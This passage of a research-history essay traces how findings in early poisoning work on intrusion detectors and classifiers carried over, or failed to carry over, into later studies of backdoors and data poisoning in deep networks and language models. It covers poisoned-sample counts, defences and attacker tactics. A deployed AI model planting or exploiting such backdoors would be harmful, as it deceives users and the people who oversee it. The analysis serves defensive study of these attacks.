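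Researchers have switched between absolute numbers and percentages when measuring the attacker's effort. Barreno and colleagues calculated a minimum number of attack points in 2006. Chen and colleagues criticised earlier studies for assuming that the attacker supplies a large share of the data, such as 20 per cent, and showed that five poisoned images among about 600,000 could be enough for one version of their attack. Later work on pretraining returned to percentages, and Souly and colleagues then argued for absolute numbers again. They cite Chen and colleagues only to explain what a backdoor is, but their main finding, that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs hardly depends on the amount of clean data, was new.

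The idea that defences should be tested against attackers who know about them also reappeared. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues warned that testing only against known attacks leads to an arms race. Koh and colleagues write that defences tested only against basic attacks "might give a false sense of security". They do not cite the 2006 paper. A more recent source seems more likely, since their reference list includes a 2018 paper on how attackers defeat defences against manipulated inputs, with "a false sense of security" in its title.

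In 2023, Carlini and colleagues again raised the question of how an attacker gets access to training data. They describe early poisoning attacks as targeting classifiers trained on carefully selected data, and treat unselected web data as a later development. But the 2006 attacks on intrusion detectors already concerned systems that learned from whatever traffic arrived, and the research on carefully selected datasets came afterwards.

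### Ideas that these papers did not take up

Kloft and Laskov's detector returned to a safe state if it rejected too much honest traffic. The equivalent for a language model would be going back to an earlier version if the new one began refusing or mishandling too many ordinary requests. Souly and colleagues list five kinds of defence against backdoors, none of which involves going back to an earlier version: looking for odd inputs, reconstructing the trigger, altering the input, repairing the model and inspecting the model.

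Poison that moves a centroid also tends to make the detector reject legitimate traffic, so a rise in false alarms is a useful warning. A well-made backdoor causes no such rise, so it would not trigger a reset based on ordinary errors. A reset might still help against poison that causes broad damage or makes a model refuse harmless requests.

None of the six papers uses Kloft and Laskov's mathematical result either, which shows that honest traffic can stop a gradual attack from moving the centre beyond a certain distance. Only one of the six cites them, to name a predecessor and to point out a weakness in how their attack points were constructed. Three of the papers, on backdoored classifiers and on support vector machines, deal with a model trained on one fixed dataset, where drift is hardly an issue.

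### The case that the older work was less useful

Some later researchers explained why they set the older assumptions aside. Gu and colleagues write that earlier work usually let the attacker control a fixed share of the data, or some of the inputs to a system that keeps learning. They consider this sensible for models that are cheap to train. Deep networks were expensive enough that people outsourced the training, so the attacker in their paper is the trainer. They knew the detector research and cited it, so this was a considered judgement about its relevance.

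*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* contrasts its attacks on language models with "classical data poisoning", which usually aims to make a classifier choose the wrong category. An open-ended question has no single correct answer, so false positives and false negatives don't cover every way a poisoned language model can fail.

The attacker and defender also move in a different order. A worm author could watch for a new signature and then release a copy that avoided it. Souly and colleagues point out that someone who poisons a training set has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then examine the data and the finished model. The worm author's tactic of dropping one red herring at a time is therefore a poor guide to pretraining, though it remains relevant to a system that keeps learning from its users.

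One older technical problem has largely disappeared with language models. After calculating the best poisoned point for a detector or spam filter, an attacker still had to find real traffic or a real message that would produce it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* left this unsolved for cases such as spam. A language model learns from the text itself, so an attacker can write the poison directly.

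These differences explain well why later researchers stopped using the centroid formulas and signature attacks, but not why they neglected ideas that apply to almost any learning system, such as poison that the defender labels correctly. A simpler explanation for that neglect is that the two literatures had different readers. The early papers appeared mostly at computer security conferences and concerned network traffic, so someone studying image classifiers or chatbots had little reason to read them.
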